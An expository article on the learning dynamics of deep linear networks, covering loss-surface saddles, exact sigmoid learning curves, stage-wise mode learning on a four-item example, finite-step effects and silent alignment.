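# Why deep linear networks learn in stages: learning timescales and the order in which solutions are reached

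## The linear network model and its loss surface

A deep linear network is an artificial neural network without activation functions. An ordinary network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies what it receives by a matrix of adjustable numbers, the weights, and then applies a nonlinear function to the result, for instance by setting every negative value to zero. A deep linear network keeps the multiplications and drops the nonlinear functions. With two weight matrices, its output for an input vector x is

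ŷ = W₂W₁x

and with N weight matrices it is

ŷ = W_N ⋯ W₂W₁x.

The entries of the in-between vectors, such as W₁x, are the activities of the hidden units, and the number of units in a hidden layer is its width. N always counts weight matrices, so N = 2 means one hidden layer. (Papers differ on this. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, call the N = 2 case a three-layer network, because they count layers of units. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, counts hidden layers.)

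A product of matrices is itself a matrix, so a single matrix can compute anything a deep linear network can. Linear units had a poor reputation in the 1980s for this reason. In *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, Baldi and Hornik (1989) report this complaint and another, that most interesting functions aren't linear. Both complaints are fair, and Saxe and colleagues expect deep linear networks to do badly on complex real-world problems.

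The model is worth studying because of how it trains. The weights of one layer multiply the weights of the next, so the training equations are nonlinear even though the network's input-output map is linear. The error can sit on a long plateau and then drop suddenly, as it often does in nonlinear networks. Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks*, call an exact solution of the learning dynamics a "gold standard" of understanding deep learning. Such a solution is a long way off for general nonlinear networks, but it is possible in important cases for linear networks with squared loss. Saxe and colleagues found that their formulas for linear networks roughly matched a nonlinear network on one task, but warned that the match probably depends on the task.

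### The training equations

The training data are pairs of an input xᵢ and a desired output yᵢ. The squared loss adds up the squared errors over all examples:

L = ½ ∑ᵢ ‖yᵢ − W₂W₁xᵢ‖².

Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers L fastest. The learning rate sets the size of the step. As the steps shrink, the path of the weights approaches a smooth curve, and a differential equation in a continuous time t describes that curve. This limit is gradient flow. For two weight matrices, Saxe and colleagues write it as

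τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(Σʸˣ − W₂W₁Σˣˣ)

τ dW₂/dt = (Σʸˣ − W₂W₁Σˣˣ)W₁ᵀ.

The time constant τ is one over the learning rate, and the superscript T marks a transpose. The data affect training only through two matrices. The input correlation matrix, Σˣˣ = ∑ᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ, describes how the inputs vary with one another. The input-output correlation matrix, Σʸˣ = ∑ᵢ yᵢxᵢᵀ, describes how strongly each output goes with each input. Two data sets that share both matrices produce the same training path from the same starting weights, even if their individual examples differ.

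The expression in brackets is the part of the input-output relation that the network still gets wrong. Each layer changes in proportion to this error multiplied by the other layer, so if W₂ is zero, W₁ doesn't change, however large the error. This coupling makes the equations nonlinear, and multiplying out the brackets gives terms with up to three weights. A network with a single weight matrix W has no such coupling, so its equation, τ dW/dt = Σʸˣ − WΣˣˣ, is linear in W.

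With N matrices the pattern is the same. Write W for the whole product, P for the product of the matrices applied after Wₗ, and Q for the product of those applied before it (an empty product counts as the identity matrix). Then

τ dWₗ/dt = Pᵀ(Σʸˣ − WΣˣˣ)Qᵀ,

so every layer's change now depends on all the others.

In general, learning depends on both correlation matrices, Σˣˣ and Σʸˣ. Whitening, a common preprocessing step, removes the dependence on Σˣˣ by linearly transforming the inputs so that Σˣˣ becomes the identity matrix. The best linear map is the ordinary least-squares solution Σʸˣ(Σˣˣ)⁻¹, which simplifies to Σʸˣ for whitened inputs.

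### Modes and their strengths

The singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a sum of simple pieces. Applied to the input-output correlation matrix, it gives

Σʸˣ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + sᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ.

Each piece takes the component of the input along the direction v, multiplies it by the number s, and outputs the result along the direction u. The v's all have length one and form right angles with each other, and so do the u's. The numbers s are called singular values. They are positive and, by convention, ordered from largest to smallest. The u and v in each piece form a mode, and their singular value is the mode's strength in the data.

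Our example is a small data set, slightly extended from one that Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) use in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* to model how children acquire concepts. The inputs are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Each is a one-hot vector, a list of four numbers with a 1 in the item's own place and 0 elsewhere. The outputs are seven properties.

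| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Move | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swim | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When the inputs are one-hot and each item occurs once, Σˣˣ is the identity, so the inputs are already white. Σʸˣ is the table above, read as a matrix with seven rows and four columns.

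A mode's strength s is the length of a weighted sum of the table's four columns. The weights come from the mode's input direction v, which assigns one number to each item. The mode that treats all living things alike gives every item the weight ½. Its weighted sum is (2, 1, 1, ½, ½, ½, ½), in the order of the rows, with squared length 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 × ¼ = 7, so its strength is √7. Giving the animals ½ and the plants −½ cancels the shared property of growing and leaves (0, 1, −1, ½, ½, −½, −½), with squared length 3 and strength √3. For the contrast between canary and salmon, the weights are 1/√2 and −1/√2. Only the entries for flying and swimming are nonzero, so the squared length is ½ + ½ = 1 and the strength is 1. The contrast between oak and rose has the same strength, with bark and petals as the nonzero entries.

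| Mode | Input direction (canary, salmon, oak, rose) | Strength |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All living things | (½, ½, ½, ½) | √7 ≈ 2.65 |
| Animals against plants | (½, ½, −½, −½) | √3 ≈ 1.73 |
| Canary against salmon | (1/√2, −1/√2, 0, 0) | 1 |
| Oak against rose | (0, 0, 1/√2, −1/√2) | 1 |

The four input directions are at right angles, and so are the four weighted sums, so these really are the singular directions. As a check, the squared strengths add up to 7 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 12, the number of 1s in the property table. Broad distinctions come out stronger than narrow ones because more items and more properties take part in them. (Saxe and colleagues average over the examples in this work instead of summing. With four items that would divide every strength by four and leave the ratios alone.)

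### Minima and saddle points

The loss is a function of all the weights, so it defines a surface with the weights as coordinates and the loss as height. Gradient flow runs downhill on this surface and can stop only at a critical point, where the gradient is zero. A critical point may be a minimum or a saddle point, and from a saddle point the loss can still fall in some direction.

Lejay, Lenotre and Toubra (2026), in *On the loss landscape of the linear neural network*, start with the smallest case, a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output. Its weights are two numbers, v and w, and its loss is ½(1 − vw)². Every point with vw = 1 is a global minimum. The only other critical point is the origin, where the loss is ½. Increasing both weights from there by a small ε lowers the loss to ½(1 − ε²)², while increasing one and decreasing the other raises it, so the origin is a saddle.

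Baldi and Hornik proved that the same holds for two weight matrices of any size, under some conditions on the data: every local minimum is global, and every other critical point is a saddle. Their minimum is unique only "up to equivalence", because for any invertible matrix C, the pair W₂C and C⁻¹W₁ has the same product as W₂ and W₁. Each minimum and each saddle therefore belongs to an infinite family of weight settings that compute the same map.

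Their theorem also identifies the saddles. With whitened inputs, the map at any critical point contains some of the modes of Σʸˣ at full strength and lacks the others entirely. The remaining error then consists only of the missing modes. If the layers carry only the modes already present, the error is orthogonal to them, and every product in the training equations is zero. Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks*, state the same result for any depth and give the loss at each critical point. For data that a linear map can fit perfectly, like the four items, that loss is half the sum of the squared strengths of the missing modes.

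| Modes in the map | Loss | Output for the canary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6 | Zero for every property |
| All living things | 2.5 | Grow 1, move ½, roots ½, the other four ¼ each |
| The above, and animals against plants | 1 | Grow 1, move 1, fly ½, swim ½, the rest 0 |
| All four | 0 | Correct |

At the saddle with loss 2.5, the network gives all four items the same output, that of an average living thing. At the saddle with loss 1, its outputs separate animals from plants but are the same for a canary and a salmon. Other saddles include a weaker mode but lack a stronger one. For example, the map at one saddle with loss 4.5 contains the mode that separates animals from plants but lacks the stronger mode shared by all four items.

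The number of hidden units limits how many modes a network can represent. A network with two hidden units can represent two, so its global minimum is the map with loss 1. In a network with more hidden units, the same map is a saddle. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) shows that solutions of a narrow network are also critical points of any wider one, a result that extends well beyond linear networks.

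The directions that lead out of a two-layer saddle can also be written explicitly. If a mode of strength s is missing and one hidden unit is idle, connecting that unit to the mode's input and output directions, each with weight ε, adds ε² of the mode to the map. The mode's share of the loss then changes from ½s² to ½(s − ε²)², a fall of about sε². If no unit is idle, the map must contain a weaker mode in place of a stronger one, and tilting the weaker direction slightly towards the stronger lowers the loss. Baldi noted that saddles at lower loss have fewer such ways out. In the example, four modes can grow from the zero map, but only two from the map with loss 1.

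The four items do not meet the conditions of the classical theorem. Baldi and Hornik assume that a certain matrix (for whitened inputs, Σʸˣ times its transpose) has full rank and distinct eigenvalues. Here that matrix has seven rows but rank four, and two modes tie at strength 1. Baldi and Hornik also discuss ties, which have only a mild effect. Any mixture of the tied modes works as well as either one, so the map at one saddle, for example, contains a single blended contrast of canary and oak against salmon and rose. *The Global Optimization Geometry of Shallow Linear Neural Networks* (Zhu, Soudry and colleagues, 2018) weakens the conditions for networks with two weight matrices. Lejay and colleagues rule out bad local minima at any depth and require only that the input matrix have full column rank, which one-hot inputs satisfy.

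### Deeper networks

Baldi and Hornik conjectured that deeper linear networks would also have no bad local minima, and Kawaguchi proved it in 2016 under conditions on the data close to theirs. He also found that some saddles are not strict when the network has three or more weight matrices. A saddle is strict if the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, has a negative eigenvalue there, which means that the surface curves downwards in some direction. With two weight matrices, every saddle is strict.

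A Hessian without negative eigenvalues doesn't show whether a critical point is a minimum or a saddle. At the origin of a network with N matrices, setting one chain of weights to ε adds a mode of strength εᴺ to the network's map and lowers the loss by about sεᴺ. For N = 2 this change is second-order, so the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue. For N = 3 it is third-order, so the Hessian is exactly zero even though the loss still decreases in that direction. Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, give x⁴/4 as an example of a function whose second derivative is also zero at x = 0, but which has its minimum there.

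Achour and colleagues worked out which saddles are strict. A saddle that holds a weaker mode while lacking a stronger one is strict at every depth. If the map holds exactly the strongest few modes, whether the saddle is strict depends on how the layers produce the map. For example, a network of three matrices has a non-strict saddle where all three are zero. The map is also zero when W₁ and W₃ are zero and W₂ is the identity, but this saddle is strict because a change of ε in each outer matrix can add ε² of a mode to the product. The distinction matters because the general theorems on gradient methods guarantee escape only from strict saddles.

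The initial weights affect which of these saddles a training run comes near. In experiments by Lejay and colleagues, gradient descent bypassed the saddles. A run that starts with weights close to zero begins near the saddle at the origin. Wendin and Altafini describe such runs as typically moving along nearly flat stretches of the surface, with a sharp drop in loss each time the network learns another mode.

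## The exact learning curve of a two-layer network

The training equations of a two-layer network are hard to solve for arbitrary starting weights. In 2013 Saxe and colleagues solved them for whitened inputs and a special family of starting weights. Under these assumptions, the matrix equations split into one small equation per mode. Each mode's learned strength follows an S-shaped curve whose timing depends on the mode's strength in the data and on the size of the starting weights.

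### From weights to modes

Take a mode with strength s, input direction v and output direction u. Two vectors, each with one entry per hidden unit, describe how the network handles it:

c = W₁v and d = W₂ᵀu.

Each entry of c is the activity of one hidden unit when the input is v, and the matching entry of d is that unit's effect on the output along u. The dot product c·d = uᵀW₂W₁v is the mode's learned strength a, the amount of u in the output when the input is v.

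The c's and d's of all the modes together contain the same information as the two weight matrices, provided that extra directions of strength zero fill up the list where the data have fewer modes than inputs or outputs. Putting them into the training equations gives, for mode i,

τ dcᵢ/dt = (sᵢ − cᵢ·dᵢ)dᵢ − ∑ⱼ (cᵢ·dⱼ)dⱼ

τ ddᵢ/dt = (sᵢ − cᵢ·dᵢ)cᵢ − ∑ⱼ (dᵢ·cⱼ)cⱼ,

where the sums run over every mode j other than i.

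Saxe and colleagues call the effect of the leading terms "cooperation." While the learned strength is below s, each of the vectors c and d moves in the direction of the other. Both get longer and more nearly parallel, so their dot product rises.

The sums describe competition between modes. If cᵢ·dⱼ isn't zero, an input along one mode's direction produces output along another's, which is an error. With the four items, for example, an overlap between the c of "all living things" and the d of "animals against plants" would make the network predict some movement for the oak. The sums push cᵢ and dⱼ towards right angles.

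This competition makes the equations hard to solve, but suitable starting weights remove it. We give each mode its own direction r in the space of hidden units, where all the r's have length one and are at right angles to each other. In the simplest case, each mode has its own hidden unit. We then start each mode with c = pr and d = qr, where p and q are ordinary numbers. The dot products between different modes are all zero, and every change in c or d points along that mode's r, so the modes never interact.

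Choosing such weights requires already knowing the modes of the data, but the solution is still useful because small random weights lead to nearly the same learning curves.

### Two scalar equations

For each mode, two numbers remain:

τ dp/dt = q(s − pq)

τ dq/dt = p(s − pq).

Multiplying the equation for p by 2p and the one for q by 2q makes their right-hand sides identical, so p² − q² never changes. Saxe and colleagues trace this to a symmetry, since doubling p and halving q doesn't change the product pq or, therefore, the loss. In physics, Noether's theorem links symmetries of this kind to conserved quantities.

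On a graph with p and q as axes, each training run therefore follows a hyperbola until it approaches the curve pq = s, where the error is zero. Adding the two equations shows that p + q keeps its sign, so p and q both end with the sign of their initial sum. Either sign gives the same input-output map. Only a run that starts with p = −q converges to the saddle at the origin.

The learned strength is a = pq, and the product rule gives

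τ da/dt = (p² + q²)(s − a).

If the weights are balanced, p equals q and p² + q² is 2a. Then

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a).

This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population growing towards a limit. The speed of learning is proportional both to how much of the mode the network has already learned and to how much is still missing. The equation is still a reference point for newer theories. *Neural LoFi with Backward Coupling* (2026) recovers it as the exact linear case of an account of how layers in nonlinear networks learn features together.

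Unbalanced layers also have an explicit solution, which *Position* (2025) gives for a network with one input and one output. The sum p + q grows by some factor while the difference p − q shrinks by the same factor. From a small start, the difference soon becomes negligible next to the sum. For example, a mode that starts with p = 0.002 and q = 0 has an initial learned strength of zero, but it soon follows the same curve as a balanced mode that starts with p = q = 0.001. Balance is also a reasonable assumption for small random weights because c and d start as random vectors with one entry per hidden unit, and Saxe and colleagues expect their lengths to be roughly equal.

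### Waiting time and rise time

The logistic equation becomes simple in terms of the ratio between the learned part of a mode and the missing part. This ratio grows exponentially:

a/(s − a) = [a₀/(s − a₀)] · exp(2st/τ).

Solving for a gives the full learning curve,

a(t) = s · exp(2st/τ) / (exp(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀).

When the network has learned half of the mode, the ratio is 1. The half-learning time is therefore

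t½ = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1).

At 10 percent of the final strength the ratio is 1/9, and at 90 percent it is 9. Between these points it grows by a factor of 81, which takes

(τ/2s) ln 81 ≈ 2.2 τ/s.

The starting strength a₀ appears in the half-time but not in the rise time. While a is tiny, it grows by a constant factor per unit of time, so a start ten times smaller delays the curve by the time needed to grow tenfold, (τ/2s) ln 10 or about 1.15 τ/s, without changing its shape. The delay is longer for weak modes than for strong ones, so shrinking the starting weights moves their curves further apart. Saxe and colleagues (2018) show that the rise takes up a vanishing fraction of the total learning time as the starting strength goes to zero.

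For the four items with τ = 1, the formulas give these times:

| Mode | Half-time, a₀ = 0.001 | 10% to 90%, a₀ = 0.001 | Half-time, a₀ = 0.000001 | 10% to 90%, a₀ = 0.000001 | Rise time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All living things (√7) | 1.49 | 1.07 to 1.90 | 2.79 | 2.38 to 3.21 | 0.83 |
| Animals against plants (√3) | 2.15 | 1.52 to 2.79 | 4.15 | 3.51 to 4.78 | 1.27 |
| Canary against salmon (1) | 3.45 | 2.35 to 4.55 | 6.91 | 5.81 to 8.01 | 2.20 |
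| Oak against rose (1) | 3.45 | 2.35 to 4.55 | 6.91 | 5.81 to 8.01 | 2.20 |

(In a balanced network each layer carries the square root of a, so these two starts correspond to layer strengths of about 0.032 and 0.001.)

With a₀ = 0.001, the order is clear but the stages overlap. When the mode for animals against plants reaches 10 percent, the mode for all living things is at 54 percent. The two narrow contrasts reach 10 percent when the mode for animals against plants is at 67 percent. The loss would fall unevenly, with no real plateaus between the modes.

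With a₀ = 0.000001 the stages no longer overlap. At t = 3.36, midway between the rises of the two broad modes, the loss is 2.33. The saddle whose map contains only the mode for all living things has a loss of 2.5, so the run is near that saddle but has already begun to leave it.

The gaps between successive half-times grow only with the logarithm of 1/a₀, so widening them substantially requires a much smaller a₀. Dividing a₀ by a thousand raises the gaps from 0.66 and 1.30 to 1.35 and 2.76, and dividing it by a thousand again would add another 0.69 and 1.46.

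Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, define learning as incremental if the stronger mode passes a high fraction of its final strength, for instance 90 percent, before the weaker mode passes a low fraction of its own, for instance 10 percent. For two weight matrices, the largest starting strength that allows this shrinks exponentially as the ratio of the two mode strengths approaches 1.

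The half-time and rise-time formulas give the exact threshold for a₀, which must be below about 0.00002 for strengths of √7 and √3. For strengths of 1.1 and 1, it must be below about 3.5 × 10⁻²¹, so in practice a two-layer network would learn two such modes at roughly the same time. The requirement is much milder for deeper networks.

### A network with one weight matrix

With a single weight matrix and whitened inputs, the learned strength b of a mode obeys

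τ db/dt = s − b,

and its solution is

b(t) = s(1 − exp(−t/τ)) + b₀ exp(−t/τ).

Without a second layer whose small weights could slow learning, the speed at which a mode is learned depends only on how much of its strength is still missing. Learning is therefore fastest at the start, and there is no plateau. From a start near zero, every mode reaches half its strength at 0.69 τ and takes 2.2 τ to go from 10 to 90 percent. These times are the same for all modes because a stronger mode has further to go but gains strength proportionally faster.

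For the four items, the single-layer network's map is always a scaled-down copy of the final one. The network starts to distinguish the canary from the salmon at the same time as it starts to distinguish animals from plants. Smaller starting weights don't change this. Both networks end at the same map for these data, so the two-layer network's stages come entirely from multiplying one layer by another.

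### Correlated inputs

Without whitening, even a single-layer network learns some input directions faster than others. *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks* (Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien, 2019) gives the solution for any input correlation matrix. The error along a principal direction of the inputs shrinks as exp(−λt/τ), where λ is the sum of the squared inputs along that direction. The order therefore depends on how much the inputs vary along each direction, not on how strongly they correlate with the outputs, and the curves are still exponentials without a plateau.

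For two layers, the simplest case is one in which the input direction of every mode is also a principal direction of the inputs. Saxe and colleagues noted in 2013 that their solution extends to this case. The equation becomes

τ da/dt = 2a(s − λa),

so the mode's final strength is s/λ instead of s. If λa replaces a as the variable, this is the old logistic equation again. The rise time is still 2.2 τ/s, and λ enters the half-time, (τ/2s) ln(s/(λa₀) − 1), only through the logarithm. The input-output correlation s still sets the order, even when it ranks the modes differently from their final strengths.

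Suppose the network sees each animal twice per pass through the data and each plant once. The best map stays the same, but s and λ both rise to 2 for the contrast between canary and salmon, while both remain 1 for the contrast between oak and rose. With a₀ = 0.001, the network now half-learns the canary-salmon contrast at time 1.73 instead of 3.45, and still half-learns the oak-rose contrast at 3.45. The two broad modes no longer have such a simple solution, because their input directions now mix animals and plants in unequal proportions and no longer match the principal directions of the inputs.

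This kind of mismatch is the general case. *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* (2026) studies it in a two-layer network with a single output and small random starting weights. Because there is only one output, Σʸˣ has one row and therefore one mode, so with whitened inputs the network would finish learning after one S-shaped rise. With correlated inputs, the map first grows along Σʸˣ, but the best map is Σʸˣ(Σˣˣ)⁻¹, which usually points in another direction, so the map still has to turn after the first rise.

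Gidel and colleagues allow a small mismatch by writing the input correlation matrix, in the coordinates of the modes, as a diagonal matrix plus a remainder of size at most ε. They prove that at time t each layer is within ε · exp(kt²) of the aligned solution, for some constant k. Using this result, they make precise the idea that small starting weights separate the stages. The weights start at e^(−δ), and time is measured in units of δ so that the waiting times stay finite as δ grows. In the limit, each learning curve becomes a step that is zero before time 1/s and s/λ afterwards.

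The error bound grows so fast with time that this limit needs almost perfect alignment. The theorem assumes that ε is exp(−δ² ln δ), which for starting weights of 0.001 is about 10⁻⁴⁰. Gidel and colleagues also measured the mismatch on image data, on a scale where 0 means perfect alignment and 1 means none. It was 0.028 for the handwritten digits of MNIST, 0.030 for the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and 0.17 for a reduced version of ImageNet. A similar measure of how far the inputs were from white was about 0.7 on all three. Alignment is therefore a more realistic assumption than white inputs, but the mismatch in these data sets is still far larger than the theorem allows.

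They also conclude that the map between two steps is the solution of reduced-rank regression, the best fit to the data that any map with that many modes can achieve. This is correct for whitened inputs, and also for a linear autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input, because its s and λ are equal for every mode.

In other cases, the first solution the network reaches may not be the best map with that number of modes. The network learns modes in decreasing order of their input-output correlation s, but learning a mode completely lowers the loss by s²/2λ. Suppose one mode has λ = 1 and final strength 1, and another has λ = 0.1 and final strength 4. Their correlations are 1 and 0.4. Learning the first mode would lower the loss by 0.5 and learning the second would lower it by 0.8, so the best map with a single mode contains the second. Starting from a₀ = 0.000001, however,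 the network half-learns the first mode at time 6.9 and the second at time 19.0.

### Finite steps

Gradient flow only approximates actual training, which takes finite steps. In 2018 Saxe and colleagues required a learning rate far below 1/s₁, where s₁ is the strength of the strongest mode, so that the weights barely change in one pass through the data. Standard estimates of the approximation error don't guarantee accuracy for very small starting weights, because they hold over a fixed length of time and the waiting times grow without limit as the starting weights shrink.

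Gidel and colleagues therefore analysed the steps directly. For aligned inputs and balanced weights, one step with learning rate η changes the learned strength from a to

a(1 + η(s − λa))².

While a is tiny, each gradient descent step multiplies it by about (1 + ηs)², slightly less than the factor of exp(2ηs) under gradient flow over the same time. Finite steps therefore make this phase about 5 percent longer when ηs is 0.1.

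Their theorem places the sequence of learned strengths between two S-shaped curves, one slightly slower than the gradient-flow curve and the other slightly faster. As the starting weights shrink, the modes appear one after another in the same order as before. This requires a learning rate that is below 1/(2s₁) and small compared with the gaps between neighbouring mode strengths. For the strengths √7, √3 and 1, the learning rate must be below about 0.15, which is not very restrictive. The proof of the faster curve wrongly takes exp(−xt) to be smaller than (1 − x)ᵗ, but the order of learning still holds because no mode can grow by more than a factor of (1 + ηs)² in a step. Gissin and colleagues also analysed finite steps with two weight matrices, and again found that separate stages need exponentially small starting weights.

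Gidel and colleagues tested the prediction on a linear autoencoder. They generated 1,000 data points in 20 dimensions from five underlying factors plus a little noise, and tracked the sum of the map's singular values during training. In an autoencoder every mode has a final strength of 1, so each newly learned mode should raise this sum by 1. The sum rose in very nearly a staircase for the two-layer network, but not for the single-layer network. The two-layer network also recovered the matrix behind the data more accurately.

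### The 2013 simulation

Saxe and colleagues tested their curves on networks with small, random starting weights, which were therefore neither decoupled nor exactly balanced. The training set paired each of 32 orthogonal input patterns with a list of 1,000 features.

The features came from a model of branching descent. Each feature starts with a random value of plus or minus one at the root of a binary tree and passes down through five levels of branching to the 32 items at the tips. On each branch, it changes sign with probability 0.1. Items with a recent common ancestor therefore have the same values for most features, and the modes range from broad divisions of the tree to narrow ones, as in the four-item example.

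The network had 32 hidden units, a learning rate of 0.0005 and a starting strength of 0.000001. Saxe and colleagues trained a linear version and a version with tanh units, which respond almost linearly to small inputs and level off for large ones. No single matrix describes a nonlinear network's input-output map, so for the tanh network they computed the correlation between its inputs and its own outputs, and measured how much of each mode this correlation contained.

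Saxe and colleagues plotted seven of the modes, from the strongest to one of the weakest. Both networks learned the modes in the predicted order, along S-shaped curves that were reasonably close to the formula. The tanh network's agreement with the formula is less surprising early in training, when its activities are small and its units are nearly linear. They did not expect the formula to remain accurate for nonlinear networks once the activities grow.

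The simulated networks tended to learn more slowly than predicted. Saxe and colleagues measured the delay as the difference between the simulated and predicted half-times, divided by the predicted half-time, over 100 runs with different random weights. They report the results only in a graph, and attribute the delay to competition between the modes and, in the tanh network, also to the nonlinearity.

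The half-time depends on a₀ only through a logarithm, which helps explain why the prediction is so insensitive to the initial weights. When s/a₀ is a million, a tenfold error in a₀ shifts the half-time by only about 17 percent. The formula does not cover the time that random weights take to separate into modes.

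## How random small weights come into line with the data

Saxe and colleagues derived the sigmoid formula by assuming that each mode starts with its own direction in the space of hidden units. Random weights don't have this alignment, but the formula still works when they are small because the training equations are almost linear near the origin. While the weights remain small, the strongest mode outgrows the others, and the network's map aligns with the data while the loss has hardly changed.

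### Growth near the origin

If every weight has a size of about ε, the product W₂W₁ has a size of about ε², which is negligible next to Σʸˣ. Dropping it from the training equations leaves

τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀΣʸˣ

τ dW₂/dt = ΣʸˣW₁ᵀ.

The input correlation matrix appears only in a product with W₂W₁, so it drops out too. Early growth therefore follows the modes of Σʸˣ whether or not the inputs are white.

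For the vectors c and d, which describe how the hidden units receive a mode and pass it on, the equations become

τ dc/dt = s d

τ dd/dt = s c.

The sum c + d grows as exp(st/τ), and the difference c − d shrinks as exp(−st/τ). After a few multiples of τ/s, both vectors are close to g · exp(st/τ), where g = ½(c₀ + d₀) is the average of their starting values. By then they are nearly parallel and nearly equal in length, as the exact solution requires.

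The mode's learned strength at this point is |g|² exp(2st/τ), which is the early part of a sigmoid with a₀ = |g|². Since |g|² is a sum over all hidden units, chance has little effect on it. With 32 hidden units, as in the 2013 simulation, and independent Gaussian weights, |g|² varies by about 25 percent from mode to mode. This variation shifts the half-time by only about 2 percent when s/a₀ is a million.

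The exact solution also needs the directions of different modes to be at right angles. Random vectors with many entries nearly are. The cosine of the angle between two of them is typically one over the square root of the number of entries, or 0.18 for 32 hidden units. The linear equations leave this overlap alone, but they make it matter less and less for the map. An input along the direction of mode j produces output along the direction of mode i with size

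(gᵢ·gⱼ) exp((sᵢ + sⱼ)t/τ).

The ratio of the unwanted output between modes 1 and 2 to the learned strength of mode 1, the strongest mode, shrinks as exp(−(s₁ − s₂)t/τ). The map's leading singular directions therefore turn towards those of mode 1.

Once mode 1 has reached full strength, competition removes the overlap itself. Substituting that strength into the full equations shows that the part of c₂ and d₂ along mode 1's hidden direction shrinks, again as exp(−(s₁ − s₂)t/τ) or faster. The rest of both vectors keeps growing as exp(s₂t/τ). Mode 2 then follows its own sigmoid from a slightly smaller start, because it has lost about 1/32 of its squared length.

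### How far ahead the strongest mode gets

Zhang and colleagues prove a theorem about the size of this lead. Their starting weights are independent Gaussian random numbers with standard deviation ε. For each hidden unit, they put the incoming and outgoing weights into a single vector and split it into a part along the strongest mode and a remainder. When the first part reaches a size of order one, the remainder almost surely has a size of order

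ε^(1 − s_next/s₁),

where s_next is the next strength below s₁.

The argument takes two steps. The leading part starts at about ε and grows as exp(s₁t/τ), so it reaches order one at

T = (τ/s₁) ln(1/ε).

By time T, the part along the next mode has grown from ε to ε · exp(s_next T/τ), which equals ε · ε^(−s_next/s₁). The other parts of the vector grow more slowly, stay constant or shrink.

For the four items, s_next/s₁ is √3/√7, or 0.65, so the exponent is 0.35. The same calculation for the two narrow contrasts gives an exponent of 0.62.

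| Starting weights ε | Leading part | Animals against plants | Each narrow contrast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.092 | 0.014 |
| 0.000001 | 1 | 0.0085 | 0.00019 |

These figures are weight sizes. A learned strength is the product of two weights, so at ε = 0.001, when the learned strength for all living things has reached 1, the learned strength for the distinction between animals and plants is still only about 0.01.

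The stronger mode's lead grows slowly as the starting weights shrink. To make the second mode's weights ten times smaller at time T, ε has to be nearly 800 times smaller. For two modes with strengths of 1.1 and 1, the exponent is only 0.09. Even at ε = 0.000001, the weaker mode has reached 0.28 when the stronger reaches 1.

The theorem covers only the linear equations, up to the point where the neglected terms matter. The exact curves for aligned weights can be used to check the error. On these curves, when the weights of the first mode reach 1, those of the second are at 0.107 for ε = 0.001 (a₀ = 0.000001) and at 0.0099 for ε = 0.000001. Both values are about 17 percent above the theorem's estimate, so the estimate has the right dependence on ε but is slightly too small.

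If several modes tie for the strongest, they all grow together, and the theorem bounds whatever lies outside their shared space. Zhang and colleagues simulated networks with three modes and found that narrower gaps between the modes' strengths shortened the plateaus. When all three modes were equally strong, only the first plateau remained, and the network went directly from the zero map to the full solution.

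Varying the number of hidden units had little effect on the loss curves. Every hidden unit has the same growth rates along the same directions, so growth separates the directions, not the units. As long as there are enough units to represent all the modes, extra ones raise |g|² in proportion to their number, but the half-time depends only logarithmically on |g|².

### Silent alignment

The direction of the map depends on ratios between growing quantities, so the size of the starting weights cancels out, whereas the loss depends on the absolute size of those quantities. In the four-item example with τ = 1, the unwanted output between the two broad modes shrinks about sixfold relative to the leading mode by time 2. With a₀ = 0.000001, the loss has by then fallen from 6 to 5.90. If a₀ is a million times smaller, the map has turned just as far, but the loss has fallen by only about 0.0000001.

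Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, named this effect silent alignment. They came to it from a question about the neural tangent kernel. This is a function K(x, x′) of two inputs, the dot product between the gradient of the network's output at x and its gradient at x′, both with respect to the weights. It measures how much training on x′ changes the output at x. Under gradient flow on the squared loss, the output at any input x changes at a rate proportional to

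∑ᵢ K(x, xᵢ)(yᵢ − f(xᵢ)),

where f is the network's function and the sum runs over the training examples.

If the kernel stays constant during training, the network learns the solution of kernel regression, a method that predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples. This happens in the lazy regime, where internal features hardly change. Atanasov and colleagues asked whether a network whose kernel changes substantially could also learn a kernel regression solution, but with its final kernel instead of its initial one.

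The network's final output is the accumulated effect of the kernel over the whole of training. The kernel contributes almost nothing while it is tiny. If it changes shape only during that period and afterwards changes only in size, nearly all of the output builds up after the kernel has taken its final shape.

A two-layer linear network with one output and whitened inputs behaves in this way. Its kernel is

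K(x, x′) = (W₁x)·(W₁x′) + |W₂|² x·x′.

The second term is the same for all input directions. In the first term, W₁ grows only along the direction v that determines the output, and after a time of order τ/s this growth outweighs the random starting weights. The kernel is then twice as large along v as along any other direction, and it keeps that shape. The loss starts to fall much later, at a time of order (τ/s) ln(s/σ²), where σ sets the scale of the starting weights. The ratio of the later time to the earlier one grows without limit as σ shrinks, but only logarithmically.

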